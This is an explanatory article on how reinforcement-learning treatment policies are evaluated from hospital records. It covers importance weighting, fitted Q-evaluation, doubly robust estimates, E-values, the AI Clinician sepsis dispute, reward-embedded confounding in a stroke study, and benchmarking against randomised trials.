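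A regression also produces predictions for treatments that nobody in a given condition received, and Jiang and Li warn that the resulting bias is hard to measure from the data. Gottesman and colleagues encountered this bias with a related method that models how a patient's condition changes. On their scale, current practice was worth about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would be worth about 50 if patients stayed as long as usual. The method estimated the learned policy's value at about 70. To reach that value, the policy would have had to prevent every death and cut the average stay by more than half.

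Fitted Q-evaluation also differs from using the values a system predicted while it was learning. Q-learning keeps the highest prediction at each step, which is often an overestimate. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, a preprint from a South Korean company, compared the two approaches for stroke patients. Across about 450 training runs, the system's own predictions were 5 to 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation.

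### Combining weights and predictions

A doubly robust estimate starts with the regression's prediction and uses the weights to correct it. For each patient, the analyst works backwards from the last step:

Dₜ = Vₜ(sₜ) + ρₜ × (rₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ))

Here ρₜ is the ratio of the two probabilities at step t, and D is zero after the last step. The part in brackets is how much better or worse the patient did than the regression predicted. The estimate is the average of D₁ over all patients. In the example, a patient who received A first has a ratio of zero and contributes the predicted 81%. Patients who received B first contribute corrections that raise or lower the average if the prediction was wrong.

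The method is called doubly robust because, with enough patients, its estimate is correct if either the regression or the model of clinicians' choices is correct. A good regression also keeps the corrections small, so the estimate usually varies less than one based on weights alone.

Both models can easily be wrong together, though, because they usually rely on the same summary of the patient. The method also depends heavily on the few patients who match. With the regression held fixed, one more death among the 40 patients who received B twice lowers the estimate by 2.5 percentage points, just as with plain importance weighting. In the sepsis data, Gottesman and colleagues found that their doubly robust estimate was too optimistic because the outcome model it used was too optimistic.

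Jiang and Li add that the analyst must evaluate the policy on patients whose records were not used to create it, a requirement that also applies to weighting. If the same records are used for both, the policy will favor some treatments because those patients happened to do well on them, and the same chance results will also raise its score.

### How withholding treatment can score well

In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning*, a study of sepsis, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) argue that a policy of withholding treatment from critically ill patients could get a very high score. Clinicians almost never withhold treatment from these patients, so almost none of the patients' records match the policy, and deaths in the other records don't count toward the score.

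Gottesman and colleagues had already seen something similar when they evaluated a policy of never giving anyone fluids or blood-pressure drugs. With one weighted estimator, this policy appeared to beat current practice, random treatment and the learned policy. Only patients who had needed neither treatment counted towards its score, and they were less ill to begin with.

For example, a hypothetical intensive care unit has 800 moderately ill patients and 200 critically ill ones. Clinicians treat all of the critically ill, and 60% of them survive. They treat half of the moderately ill, 95% of whom survive with or without treatment. The survival rate across all 1,000 patients is 88%. Under a policy of never treating, only the 400 untreated patients match, all of them moderately ill. Of these, 380 survived, so weighted importance sampling estimates the policy's survival rate at 95%. If every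 critically ill patient would die without treatment, the policy's true survival rate is 76%.

Plain importance weighting gives 2 × 380 ÷ 1,000, or 76%. This is correct only because a missing patient adds nothing to the total and so counts as a death. If the designers had set the reward at 0 for survival and −1 for death, missing patients would have counted as survivors and the estimate would have implied 96% survival.

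Regression can produce the same mistake. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The data contained no equally sick patients who went untreated. The policies therefore favored a rarely tried option that might be better over one with known poor results.

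Some researchers have used a simpler method, plotting mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. If mortality is lowest where the gap is zero, the plot suggests that the policy is good. Gottesman and colleagues made the same plot for a policy of random treatment and a policy of no treatment, and both produced the same U-shaped curve as the learned policy. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, which can create this curve even for a useless policy.

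### Checking an estimate

A low effective sample size is the easiest warning to spot. Pei and colleagues evaluated a random policy on 500 sepsis patients and found an effective sample size of 1.0, because one patient had a weight 494 times the average. They also capped the ratio at each step at 20. Such a cap stops a few patients from dominating the estimate but introduces bias. Fitted Q-evaluation does not use these weights, so effective sample size doesn't directly measure its precision, but a low value suggests that the regression may be extrapolating.

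A high effective sample size can be misleading too. In the hypothetical intensive care unit, the never-treat policy has an effective sample size of 400, which seems large enough, but none of the patients included in the calculation were critically ill.

Analysts therefore need to check overlap separately for each kind of patient and at each step. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) does this by identifying, at each decision, the patients whose history still fits a strategy and then those whose next decision also fits. Where clinicians never take the proposed action, the weight is undefined. Analysts can also check the average weight, which should be close to 1 if overlap holds and the model of clinicians' choices is right. For the never-treat policy it is 0.8, because a fifth of the patients have no untreated counterpart.

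A check of covariate balance compares the recorded characteristics of the weighted patients with those of the whole group. Critically ill patients make up 20% of the unit but none of the weighted patients, so the check would reveal the problem. When there are several decisions, the analyst has to repeat the check at each one, comparing the patients who continue to follow the policy with everyone who had followed it up to then. A single comparison at the end would mix differences that existed before treatment with differences that treatment caused. The check cannot show whether unrecorded characteristics are balanced.

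Comparing several estimators can reveal further problems. In the sepsis data, the learned policy appeared better than current practice under a doubly robust estimator, but not under an estimator that used weights alone. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*, ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis records and found that algorithms' apparent performance could change significantly with the evaluation metric.

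When estimators disagree, at least one of them is wrong or very imprecise. Agreement is less informative because the estimators all use the same records, usually with the same summary of the patient, and rely on the assumption that every important reason for choosing a treatment is in the data. If oncologists give frail patients a gentler drug without recording their frailty, every estimator could make the stronger drug look better only because the patients who received it were fitter.

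### Unrecorded confounders and the E-value

No calculation on the records can rule out this kind of confounding, but researchers can work out how strong it would have to be to explain a result. This is called sensitivity analysis. One common measure is the E-value, which the epidemiologists VanderWeele and Ding proposed in 2017. It is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond the factors already accounted for, to explain away the observed association. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1:

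E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Suppose patients on drug B are twice as likely to survive as similar patients on drug A, a risk ratio of 2. The E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. An unrecorded factor such as fitness could fully explain the result if it raised both the chance of receiving B and the chance of survival by a factor of 3.4. If one link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. Clinicians have to judge whether an unrecorded factor that strong is plausible. For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst takes its inverse before calculating the E-value.

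A high E-value can give false reassurance. In Rhee's study of drugs to prevent clots after a stroke, fitted Q-evaluation gave the learned policy a gain of 0.0101 over current practice, equivalent to roughly 0.06 points on a disability scale from 0 to 6. The approximate E-value was 18.37, and few unrecorded factors could be that strong. But a gain in policy value is not a risk ratio, and Rhee's conversion divides the gain by its standard error, so even a tiny gain can get a large E-value if the estimate is precise.

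Disability three months after a stroke depends heavily on the stroke's severity, so Rhee also used patients' admission data to predict their later disability and early deterioration, then removed the predicted part from the reward. The gain fell to 0.0025, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The E-value could not have revealed this problem because it concerns unrecorded factors, and severity was recorded.

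In principle, removing a prediction based only on admission data should lower the value of a given policy and of current practice equally, so the gain should not change. The fall in the gain therefore suggests that the regression had not fully adjusted for severity, although a system trained on a different reward may also learn a different policy. Rhee presents the correction as a stress test, not as a way to find the true treatment effect.

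### Restricting the policy to common treatments

Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating only policies that stay close to what clinicians already do, since records contain little information about other policies. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025) build this restriction into the policy. They fit decision trees that sort patients into groups according to how clinicians treat them. The simplest policy gives every patient the most common treatment in their group. A looser version considers the two or three most common treatments and either assigns them in the proportions clinicians use or picks the one with the best average outcome.

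Matsson and colleagues tested these policies on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 11,482 with sepsis. They used weighted importance sampling and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. The arthritis reward is 10 minus a disease activity score, so higher is better. The sepsis reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death. Of the four reinforcement-learning policies they tried, the table shows the one with the highest effective sample size.

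| Policy | Arthritis: value | Arthritis: effective sample size | Sepsis: value | Sepsis: effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common, in clinicians' proportions | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best average outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning | −1.8 | 7 | 83.0 | 19 |
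| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Random treatment has the highest sepsis score, equivalent to about 99% survival, but its effective sample size is fewer than two patients. The three highest sepsis scores all have effective sample sizes below 20. Without the effective sample size column, a reader might conclude that doctors should choose doses at random.

The results for the most common treatment are much better supported. In arthritis, disease activity was about 1.8 points lower per treatment stage than under current practice. The middle half of the 50 estimates ran from 0.4 to 0.8, well above the −1.1 for current practice. In sepsis, the gain equaled little more than one percentage point of survival. The middle half of the estimates ran from 66.8 to 82.9, which includes the value for current practice. Choosing among the three most common treatments narrowed the range to 73.7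 to 76.6.

Even the arthritis result could partly reflect confounding. The most common choice is often to continue the current drug, and patients who are doing well are more likely to do so. If the records don't fully capture how well patients are doing, those whose treatment matches the policy will look better for reasons unrelated to it. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded confounders may remain.

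A similar approach gives advice only when clinicians already treat similar patients in several reasonable ways. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* does this for patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Its policies scored higher than current practice with each of three rewards, and their effective sample sizes were between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice.

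Under these restrictions, the policy cannot propose anything new. Matsson (2025) acknowledges in the doctoral thesis *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* that the need for evaluation limits which policies researchers can consider. If 70% of clinicians give the better of two drugs, a policy of following the majority extends that choice to the other 30% of patients. If 70% give the worse drug, the policy extends that mistake, although researchers may detect it in the records because many patients received the alternative. The policy could not recommend a better drug that clinicians have hardly ever used.

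## What studies on hospital records have found

The AI Clinician is a reinforcement-learning system that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues estimated in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) that its policy would perform far better than current practice. Critics soon argued that the evaluation method favoured the system. The dispute still matters because many later studies have used the same records and much the same design.

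### How the AI Clinician learned its policy

Sepsis often causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors treat the low pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure mainly by narrowing the blood vessels. Too much fluid can do harm, and nobody knows the best balance of fluids and vasopressors for an individual patient, so practice varies widely.

Komorowski and colleagues developed the system using data from 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at one American teaching hospital. They extracted 48 variables, such as age, existing illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results, for up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. They divided this period into four-hour steps and used a clustering program to sort the steps into 750 groups with similar measurements, called states. At each step, the system could choose one of five fluid doses and one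 of five vasopressor doses, giving 25 combinations.

Using 80% of the admissions, the team counted how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each combination of doses. These frequencies served as a simple simulation of intensive care. Survival at 90 days earned 100 points, death lost 100, and nothing else affected the score. The program calculated the expected reward from each state under a starting policy, switched to any treatment with a higher expected reward, and repeated these steps until no switch helped. The team barred it from choosing combinations that doctors had rarely used for patients in the same state.

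The policy depended on how the clustering program grouped the patients, so the team built 500 versions with different groupings. They evaluated each by weighted importance sampling on the remaining 20% of admissions and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit. The best of 500 scores is probably partly due to luck, so the team tested the chosen policy again on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. They used survival to hospital discharge as the outcome because 90-day survival was unavailable. A second database protects against a lucky choice, but not against a bias present in both databases, such as doctors giving more drugs to sicker patients.

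In the second database, the median estimate was 84.5 points for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for current practice. Taken literally, this means mortality would fall from about 22% to 8%. The conversion is rough, since only 16.4% of these patients died in hospital, but any reduction close to that size would be extraordinary. The paper notes that all attempts to develop new treatments to reduce sepsis deaths had failed over the previous 10 to 15 years.

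The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the second database received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had been close to the recommended ones, but this adds little evidence for the policy, because Gottesman and colleagues obtained the same U-shaped mortality curve for policies of random treatment and no treatment.

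### Why a policy of giving no drugs scored well

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed a strange result in the original paper by Komorowski's team. A policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than current practice in most of the 500 versions.

Jeter and colleagues blamed weighted importance sampling, which gives little or no weight to patients whose treatment did not match the policy. They argued that this could have raised the AI Clinician's score too, if its recommendations differed from doctors' treatment of the patients most likely to die. About two-thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor, so the good outcomes of many less severely ill patients could also raise the score of a policy that recommended little treatment.

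Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy reflected only the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way. If it had, they argued, it would mostly have recommended no treatment, but it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also pointed out that current practice had the lowest score of the three, even though it was closer to the no-drug policy than the AI Clinician was.

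This reply shows that the AI Clinician had not simply learned to withhold drugs. But a policy can recommend more vasopressor on average and still match mainly the treatment of less severely ill patients, because a patient receives much weight only if their treatment matches the policy at several steps. Settling the question would require comparing how ill the weighted patients were with how ill all the patients in the database were.

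The reply includes some evidence on overlap. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of recorded treatment choices matched the recommended one, while in the other 237, 5% or less did. For a single decision, 5% of a large database might be enough, but the average stay in these data lasted about 14 steps.

Jeter and colleagues had also asked for evidence that the simulation fitted the data. Komorowski and colleagues responded by simulating 2.5 million stays under current practice. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records, and the average length of stay was 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42. The match is close, but it tests the simulation only on the treatments doctors usually gave. The AI Clinician's estimated advantage came from choosing other treatments, for which the simulation had data from fewer patients.

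Some of the criticism was less convincing. Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the work with their own program, one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. Their best policy had an estimated mortality of roughly 30%, compared with 40% under current practice. For one patient, however, it recommended no treatment for several hours while blood pressure was below the usual target. Komorowski and colleagues replied that a different program trained on different patients could not show whether their own results were reproducible. They added that excluding patients who had not received both drugs removed one of the hardest decisions in sepsis, whether to start a drug at all. They also questioned the choice of patient, whose doctors had themselves tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours, probably for reasons missing from the data.

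Jeter and colleagues also calculated that 83.5% of patients in the second database had sepsis, and they took this implausible rate as a sign of biased selection. According to Komorowski and colleagues, the calculation left out about 900,000 patients who had no antibiotics or no tests for infection, and including them lowered the rate to about 10.4%. Another concern is harder to dismiss. In the first hospital's data, patients who received 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended had almost twice the mortality, but in the second database the same shortfall made no visible difference. If the recommended dose explained the lower mortality, one would expect the two patterns to be more similar.

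Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was far from ready for use as a medical device. Members of the team also worked with Gottesman on guidelines for the field, published in January 2019. Both sides of the dispute therefore agreed that the system needed prospective testing, but they disagreed about how strong a reason the estimated benefit gave to expect success.

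### What a four-hour step can hide

A patient's condition can change a great deal in four hours. Suppose a patient's average blood pressure is 75 mmHg for three hours and 50 for one, and a doctor gives a vasopressor during the hour at 50. The average over the four-hour step is about 69, which is above the usual target of 65. In the summarised data, a patient with acceptable blood pressure appears to have received a vasopressor for no reason. Jeter and colleagues point out that a program trained on such data could learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

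The order of events within a step can also get lost. If a doctor raises a dose at 12.30 and the laboratory reports a blood test at 15.00, both may go into the same step from noon to 16.00. The program may then treat the test result as something the doctor knew when choosing the dose, although the dose could have partly caused it. The original AI Clinician paper acknowledges that the system had access to some laboratory values before doctors would have had them. An evaluation on the same records can't reveal this advantage because it uses the same summaries, but the system would lose it at the bedside, where it would have to wait for results as doctors do.

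The 750 states also did not include trends, so a patient whose blood pressure had been falling for eight hours could be in the same state as one who was recovering, and would then get the same recommendation.

Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that four-hour steps were coarse and called them a compromise between detecting rapid changes and having enough data. Shorter steps make a policy harder to evaluate. A 72-hour record contains 18 four-hour decisions but 72 one-hour decisions, and a patient's treatment has to match the policy at many more of them for the record to count fully in a weighted estimate. Researchers can keep the longer steps and still avoid some of the confusion about timing if they use only measurements available before each treatment decision.

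The two teams also disagreed about what to reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward the system for restoring blood pressure during treatment, since that is what vasopressors do. Komorowski and colleagues preferred to reward only survival, because randomised trials had found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets.

### Later claims and independent audits

Other teams have since reported large gains. Rhee's stroke drug study, described earlier, cites a 2024 sepsis study by Choi and colleagues that claimed an improvement of ten percentage points, and a 2025 study of coronary artery disease by Ghasemi and colleagues that claimed 32%. Ghasemi's team used weighted importance sampling, as the AI Clinician study did, while Choi's team compared matched patients. None of the three studies reported a fitted Q-evaluation, so readers cannot tell whether a second kind of estimate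 would have agreed.

These claims also support one another less than they would if each study had used different records. By March 2019, more than a dozen preprints had used the AI Clinician team's sepsis dataset. If doctors at the original hospital gave some drugs for reasons missing from its records, every study of those records could have the same bias.

In some of the sepsis experiments by Luo, Pan and colleagues, random treatment scored higher than the trained policies. A random policy is a useful control because it has learned nothing from the data, so an evaluation method that ranks it first is probably measuring noise or bias.

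In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) looked for the problem at an earlier stage by checking covariate balance. Researchers routinely do this when they study treatment effects in observational data, but Spear and colleagues found no such check in the reinforcement-learning studies of sepsis and mechanical ventilation they reviewed.

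Spear and colleagues used the sepsis data with the same 25 dose combinations and up to 18 four-hour steps. Several recent studies had not modelled how likely doctors were to choose each treatment, so they trained their own models and kept the best one. They then compared patients who had received different treatment sequences. A common rule of thumb is that the groups should differ by less than 0.25 on a standardised scale for each characteristic, and the weighted sepsis data failed this test. Among patients held back from training, weighting made the groups more similar for only the first two steps, and after that it usually made them less similar.

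Much of the difficulty comes from the number of possible treatment sequences. With 25 choices at each step, there are 625 sequences after two steps and 15,625 after three, which is almost as many as there were admissions in the AI Clinician's development data, so many sequences have few patients or none. When Spear and colleagues considered only the five fluid doses, weighting helped for the first four steps. Training the model of doctors' choices on shorter stays also sometimes helped. These results are a reason to study one drug over a short period, even though such studies answer a narrower question.

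Spear and colleagues found that two common methods of controlling extreme weights appeared to improve the balance check at every step, but that at later steps the apparent improvement came from the methods themselves. The first method caps the weights. If the cap is 100, two patients whose sequences had probabilities of one in 8,000 and one in a million both get a weight of 100, although the second should count 125 times as much as the first. Once every weight reaches the cap, the weighted comparison is the same as an unweighted one. The second method divides each patient's weight by the total weight of everyone who received the same sequence. If only one patient received it, that patient's share is always 1, regardless of the probability estimated by the model of doctors' choices.

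Spear and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the checks failed because of unrecorded differences between patients, a poor model of doctors' choices, or too few patients for the check to work. Their study therefore doesn't prove that the published sepsis policies are harmful or that their estimated gains are false. Their test was also broader than evaluating a single policy requires, since it compared many sequences that a given policy might never recommend. Still, a claim of benefit over 18 steps needs evidence that the patients behind the estimate are comparable, and on these data the standard check could not provide it beyond the first few steps.

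### How severity of illness became a treatment gain

Rhee studied drugs that reduce the risk of further clots after an ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to part of the brain. The study used data from a registry of 20 South Korean hospitals on 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. Rhee left out earlier patients because doctors had treated them differently. The AI system chose treatment twice, during acute care and at discharge, each time from six options that combined antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and cholesterol-lowering statins in different ways.

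Overlap was low even with two decisions. At discharge, 59% of patients received two antiplatelet drugs and only 2.5% received an anticoagulant alone. For one learned policy, the effective sample size was 94, or 0.21% of the patients. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation, but acknowledged that this method could be wrong if its regression fit the data poorly.

The systems' own predictions were 5 to 131 times as large as the fitted Q-evaluation estimates and would have been a poor substitute for them. Rhee cites an earlier comparison by Tang and Wiens, in which fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies much more accurately than the systems' own predictions did. As an illustration, Rhee suggests that published gains of 0.10 to 0.32 might shrink to between 0.001 and 0.003 under fitted Q-evaluation. That calculation uses a factor near the top of the range, whereas a factor of 5 would leave gains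 of 0.02 to 0.064. Neither factor applies directly to the three well-known studies above, because they used weighting or matching. The comparison is stronger evidence against trusting a system's own predictions than of how far any particular study went wrong.

Fitted Q-evaluation did not remove every problem, because the estimated gain still varied with the choice of reward. Rhee's basic reward depended mainly on disability three months after the stroke, on a scale from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. With this reward, the learned policy showed a small gain over current practice (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for patients who deteriorated markedly within the first 72 hours, the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

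Rhee subtracted predicted outcomes from the reward to remove the influence of severity. The model that predicted disability used 743 facts known at admission, but not treatment, and explained about 70% of the variation. The table shows how the estimated gain changed when Rhee applied the correction to disability, to early deterioration or to both.

| What the reward measured | Estimated gain | 95% confidence interval | Approximate E-value |
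|---|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 | 4.70 |
| Disability, plus a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 | 18.37 |
| Disability compared with prediction | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 | 3.50 |
| Disability compared with prediction, plus the original penalty | −0.0065 | −0.011 to −0.002 | Not reported |
| Disability and deterioration both compared with prediction | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 | 2.65 |

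The gain in the last row is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.291). The row above shows that, with the same patients and learning method, changing only how the reward counted final disability turned an apparently convincing gain into an apparently convincing loss.

Rhee calls this problem reward-embedded confounding, meaning that the reward reflects how ill patients were to begin with. It can produce a false gain. Suppose drugs A and B work equally well, and the regression treats 100 patients as alike even though 50 had milder strokes. The milder group averages 1 point of disability and the more severe group averages 3. Doctors give drug A to 40 of the milder patients and 10 of the severe ones, and drug B to everyone else. Average disability is 1.4 points on drug A and 2.6 on drug B, so a policy of always giving A seems to reduce average disability from 2 points to 1.4. If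 the analyst first subtracts each patient's expected disability of 1 or 3, both drugs average zero and the gain disappears.

The correction works in this example because the prediction uses a difference between patients that the regression missed. Something similar may have happened in the stroke study, where the prediction used 743 facts about each patient and the learned policy used 421.

The E-value could not be used to detect this, because it concerns unrecorded factors and stroke severity was recorded. Adding the penalty for early deterioration tied the reward more closely to severity, yet it raised the E-value from 4.70 to 18.37 and made the result look more secure. The E-value for the largest three-month gain also ranged from about 18 to 302, depending on how many of the repeated training runs Rhee treated as independent.

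In another analysis, of 35,744 patients with a year of follow-up, the same correction reduced a gain of 0.0133 to −0.0004. Rhee also estimated the effect of statins without reinforcement learning, and the correction removed 75% of the apparent benefit. None of the drug comparisons showed a statistically significant reduction in further ischaemic strokes, which most of these drugs are meant to prevent.

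This study also has limitations. Rhee, its only author, works for JLK, a company that develops AI for stroke care. The data come from one national registry, mostly from large specialist hospitals that follow guidelines closely, which leaves less room for a policy to improve on current practice. Rhee excluded patients with missing outcomes, who had more severe strokes on average than those included. The correction may have removed some real treatment benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate. The p-values come from 15 training runs on overlapping groups of the same patients, so they probably overstate the certainty of the estimates. Because 98% of the recorded features barely changed between the two decisions, the study provides little evidence about long treatment sequences.

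The original claim remains unsupported despite those limits. A gain of 0.0101 is about 6% of the smallest change in disability that Rhee counts as meaningful to patients. The study is useful mainly because it shows that a result from fitted Q-evaluation can have a small p-value and pass a sensitivity check, yet still depend on how the reward accounts for severity.

### Choosing which policies and questions to test

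Record studies are useful for rejecting weak policies before any patient is treated under them. In Rhee's first comparison of learning methods, one policy scored below current practice, and its confidence interval did not include zero. A team could reasonably reject that policy, as well as any policy that recommends treatments almost nobody received or that beats current practice only under an evaluation that also favours random treatment.

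Some good policies will fail these tests. For example, a policy that rightly gives a stronger drug to sicker patients can look harmful if the analysis doesn't fully adjust for severity. Setting aside a good policy means missing an opportunity, but accepting a harmful one could kill patients, so it makes sense to require less evidence to set a policy aside than to use it.

Researchers can also use records to find disagreements worth testing. When doctors' vasopressor doses differed from the AI Clinician's recommendations, the doctors had given less in about 75% of cases. A randomised trial could compare earlier or more generous use of vasopressors with current practice, without testing all 25 dose combinations. Rhee's analysis of stroke data suggested that statins might have larger effects after severe strokes. Rhee presents this as a question for a trial, because few patients went without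 statins and the estimates for them were uncertain. The policy also seemed to offer more benefit to hospitals whose doctors disagreed with it more often, but that pattern disappeared when Rhee removed expected outcomes from the reward.

A larger database might not have prevented that false lead, because adding patients reduces random error but not bias from how doctors chose treatments. Suppose a policy has no effect, but incomplete adjustment for severity adds two percentage points to its estimated survival. The confidence interval would probably include zero with a few hundred patients, but with a million it could be narrow enough to exclude zero and make the false benefit look real.

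## Checking estimates against randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments at random, so doctors' choices cannot bias the comparison. Few trials have tested the sequences that AI systems propose, but researchers can use trials to check estimates from patient records. They can analyse the records according to a trial's protocol, and they can test whether the same data and methods reproduce known trial results.

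### A protocol for a two-stage sequence

Target trial emulation begins with the protocol of a hypothetical trial. Zhao and colleagues set out such a protocol for the first treatment of metastatic lung cancer, and the table extends it to a second treatment.

| Part of the protocol | Lung cancer example |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with untreated metastatic non-small-cell lung cancer, no targetable mutation, PD-L1 on at least half the tumour cells, and no medical reason to rule out either strategy |
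| Strategy A | Immunotherapy alone; within six weeks of progression, platinum chemotherapy if the patient is fit enough, otherwise care for symptoms only |
| Strategy B | Immunotherapy with platinum chemotherapy; within six weeks of progression, docetaxel (a different chemotherapy drug) if the patient is fit enough, otherwise care for symptoms only |
| Assignment | Chance would decide in a trial; in the records, the analyst adjusts for fitness, extent of disease and other recorded reasons for each choice |
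| Start of follow-up | The day of the first treatment decision, under both strategies |
| Outcome | Average survival time over the first three years |
| Analysis | Compare all eligible patients, adjusting at both decisions and for patients who leave the records |

Both strategies also cover patients who never reach the second decision. Someone who dies before progression, or whose tumour never grows again, has followed the strategy completely. "Fit enough" needs a definition that the analyst can apply to the records, such as a fitness score from the month before.

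Trials usually compare patients by the treatment they were first assigned, whatever happens later. In this example, that comparison would show whether to begin with the combination if doctors then choose second treatments as they do now. To evaluate the whole sequence, the analyst has to stop counting patients once they depart from it and give more weight to similar patients who stay on it.

Many emulations assess only the first step of a treatment sequence. In *Chronic Kidney Disease-Mineral and Bone Disorder Management in 4D*, Thompson, Tashman and Scialla (2025) describe one that their team ran in dialysis patients with raised parathyroid hormone. Patients whose clinicians increased a drug within 30 days of a test result had fewer deaths and better cardiovascular outcomes than the others. The analysis could not account for later dose changes, although clinicians adjust these drugs repeatedly.

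### How a wrong start creates immortal time bias

Suppose 200 lung cancer patients start on immunotherapy alone. Forty die within six months. The cancer progresses at six months in the other 160, and 80 of them receive chemotherapy while 80 receive care for symptoms only. Assume that chemotherapy has no effect and that doctors choose it regardless of the patient's condition, so survival is the same in both groups. Half of each group is alive at 18 months.

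If an analyst groups patients by the treatment they eventually received but counts survival from the first day, 40 of 80 chemotherapy patients survived (50%), compared with 40 of 120 in the other group (33%), which includes the 40 early deaths. Chemotherapy seems to add 17 percentage points, but only because patients had to live for six months to receive it. Epidemiologists call those months immortal time because nobody in the chemotherapy group could have died during them.

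To compare only the second treatments, the analyst can start follow-up at progression, and survival is 50% in both groups. To compare the whole sequences, the analyst can make two copies of each patient's record, one for each strategy, so that the 40 early deaths count under both. At six months, the analyst drops the copy whose strategy the patient is no longer following and counts each remaining copy twice, to stand in for a similar patient's dropped copy. Estimated survival is (2 × 40) ÷ 200, or 40%, under both strategies.

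Survivor bias tends to grow with the length of the sequence, because patients have to live longer to complete it. It can also reverse a conclusion. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish registry study that emulated IDEAL, a trial comparing early and late starts to dialysis. The emulation agreed with the trial, but traditional analyses that introduced survivor bias reversed the association.

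Such errors are common. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 observational drug studies published in 2022, 70% of which had at least one bias that the investigators introduced through the study's design. The TARGET statement, published in 2025, is meant to make these errors easier to see. According to *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline*, its 21-item checklist requires researchers to describe each part of the target trial and how they reproduced it with the data. It also encourages them to state their assumptions and test these with sensitivity analyses. *PLOS Medicine* now asks researchers to follow TARGET in new emulation studies, as Lumbard (2025) announced in *Raising the bar for causal inference*.

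A study with a completed TARGET checklist may still be of poor quality, and *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* warns against using TARGET to judge a study's risk of bias.

### RCT-DUPLICATE

A good protocol prevents mistakes in timing, but it can't supply missing data. Researchers can look for the remaining bias by benchmarking, which means applying the dataset and method to a question that a randomised trial has already answered before trusting them with a new one.

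*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports on RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that emulated 32 drug trials using three American insurance databases. For each trial, the team matched patients who started one treatment with similar patients who started the other, using more than 100 characteristics from before treatment. They registered the protocol for each trial before comparing outcomes.

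Across the trials, the correlation between the database estimates and the trial results was 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. The database estimate fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval in 66% of the pairs. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the team could reproduce closely and 0.53 for the rest.

The table gives hazard ratios for five of the trials. A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event, such as a heart attack, occurs in two groups. A ratio below 1 favours the treatment under test.

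| Trial and condition | Trial result | Database result before matching | Database result after matching | Main obstacle to emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER, diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 | None serious |
| HORIZON-PFT, osteoporosis | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 | The drug's effect was delayed, and patients in ordinary care stop treatment sooner |
| PLATO, acute coronary disease | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 | Treatment began in hospital, where the databases do not record drugs |
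| SAVOR-TIMI, diabetes | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 | A much cheaper drug stood in for placebo |
| IMPACT, chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 | Trial patients had to stop their usual treatment on entry |

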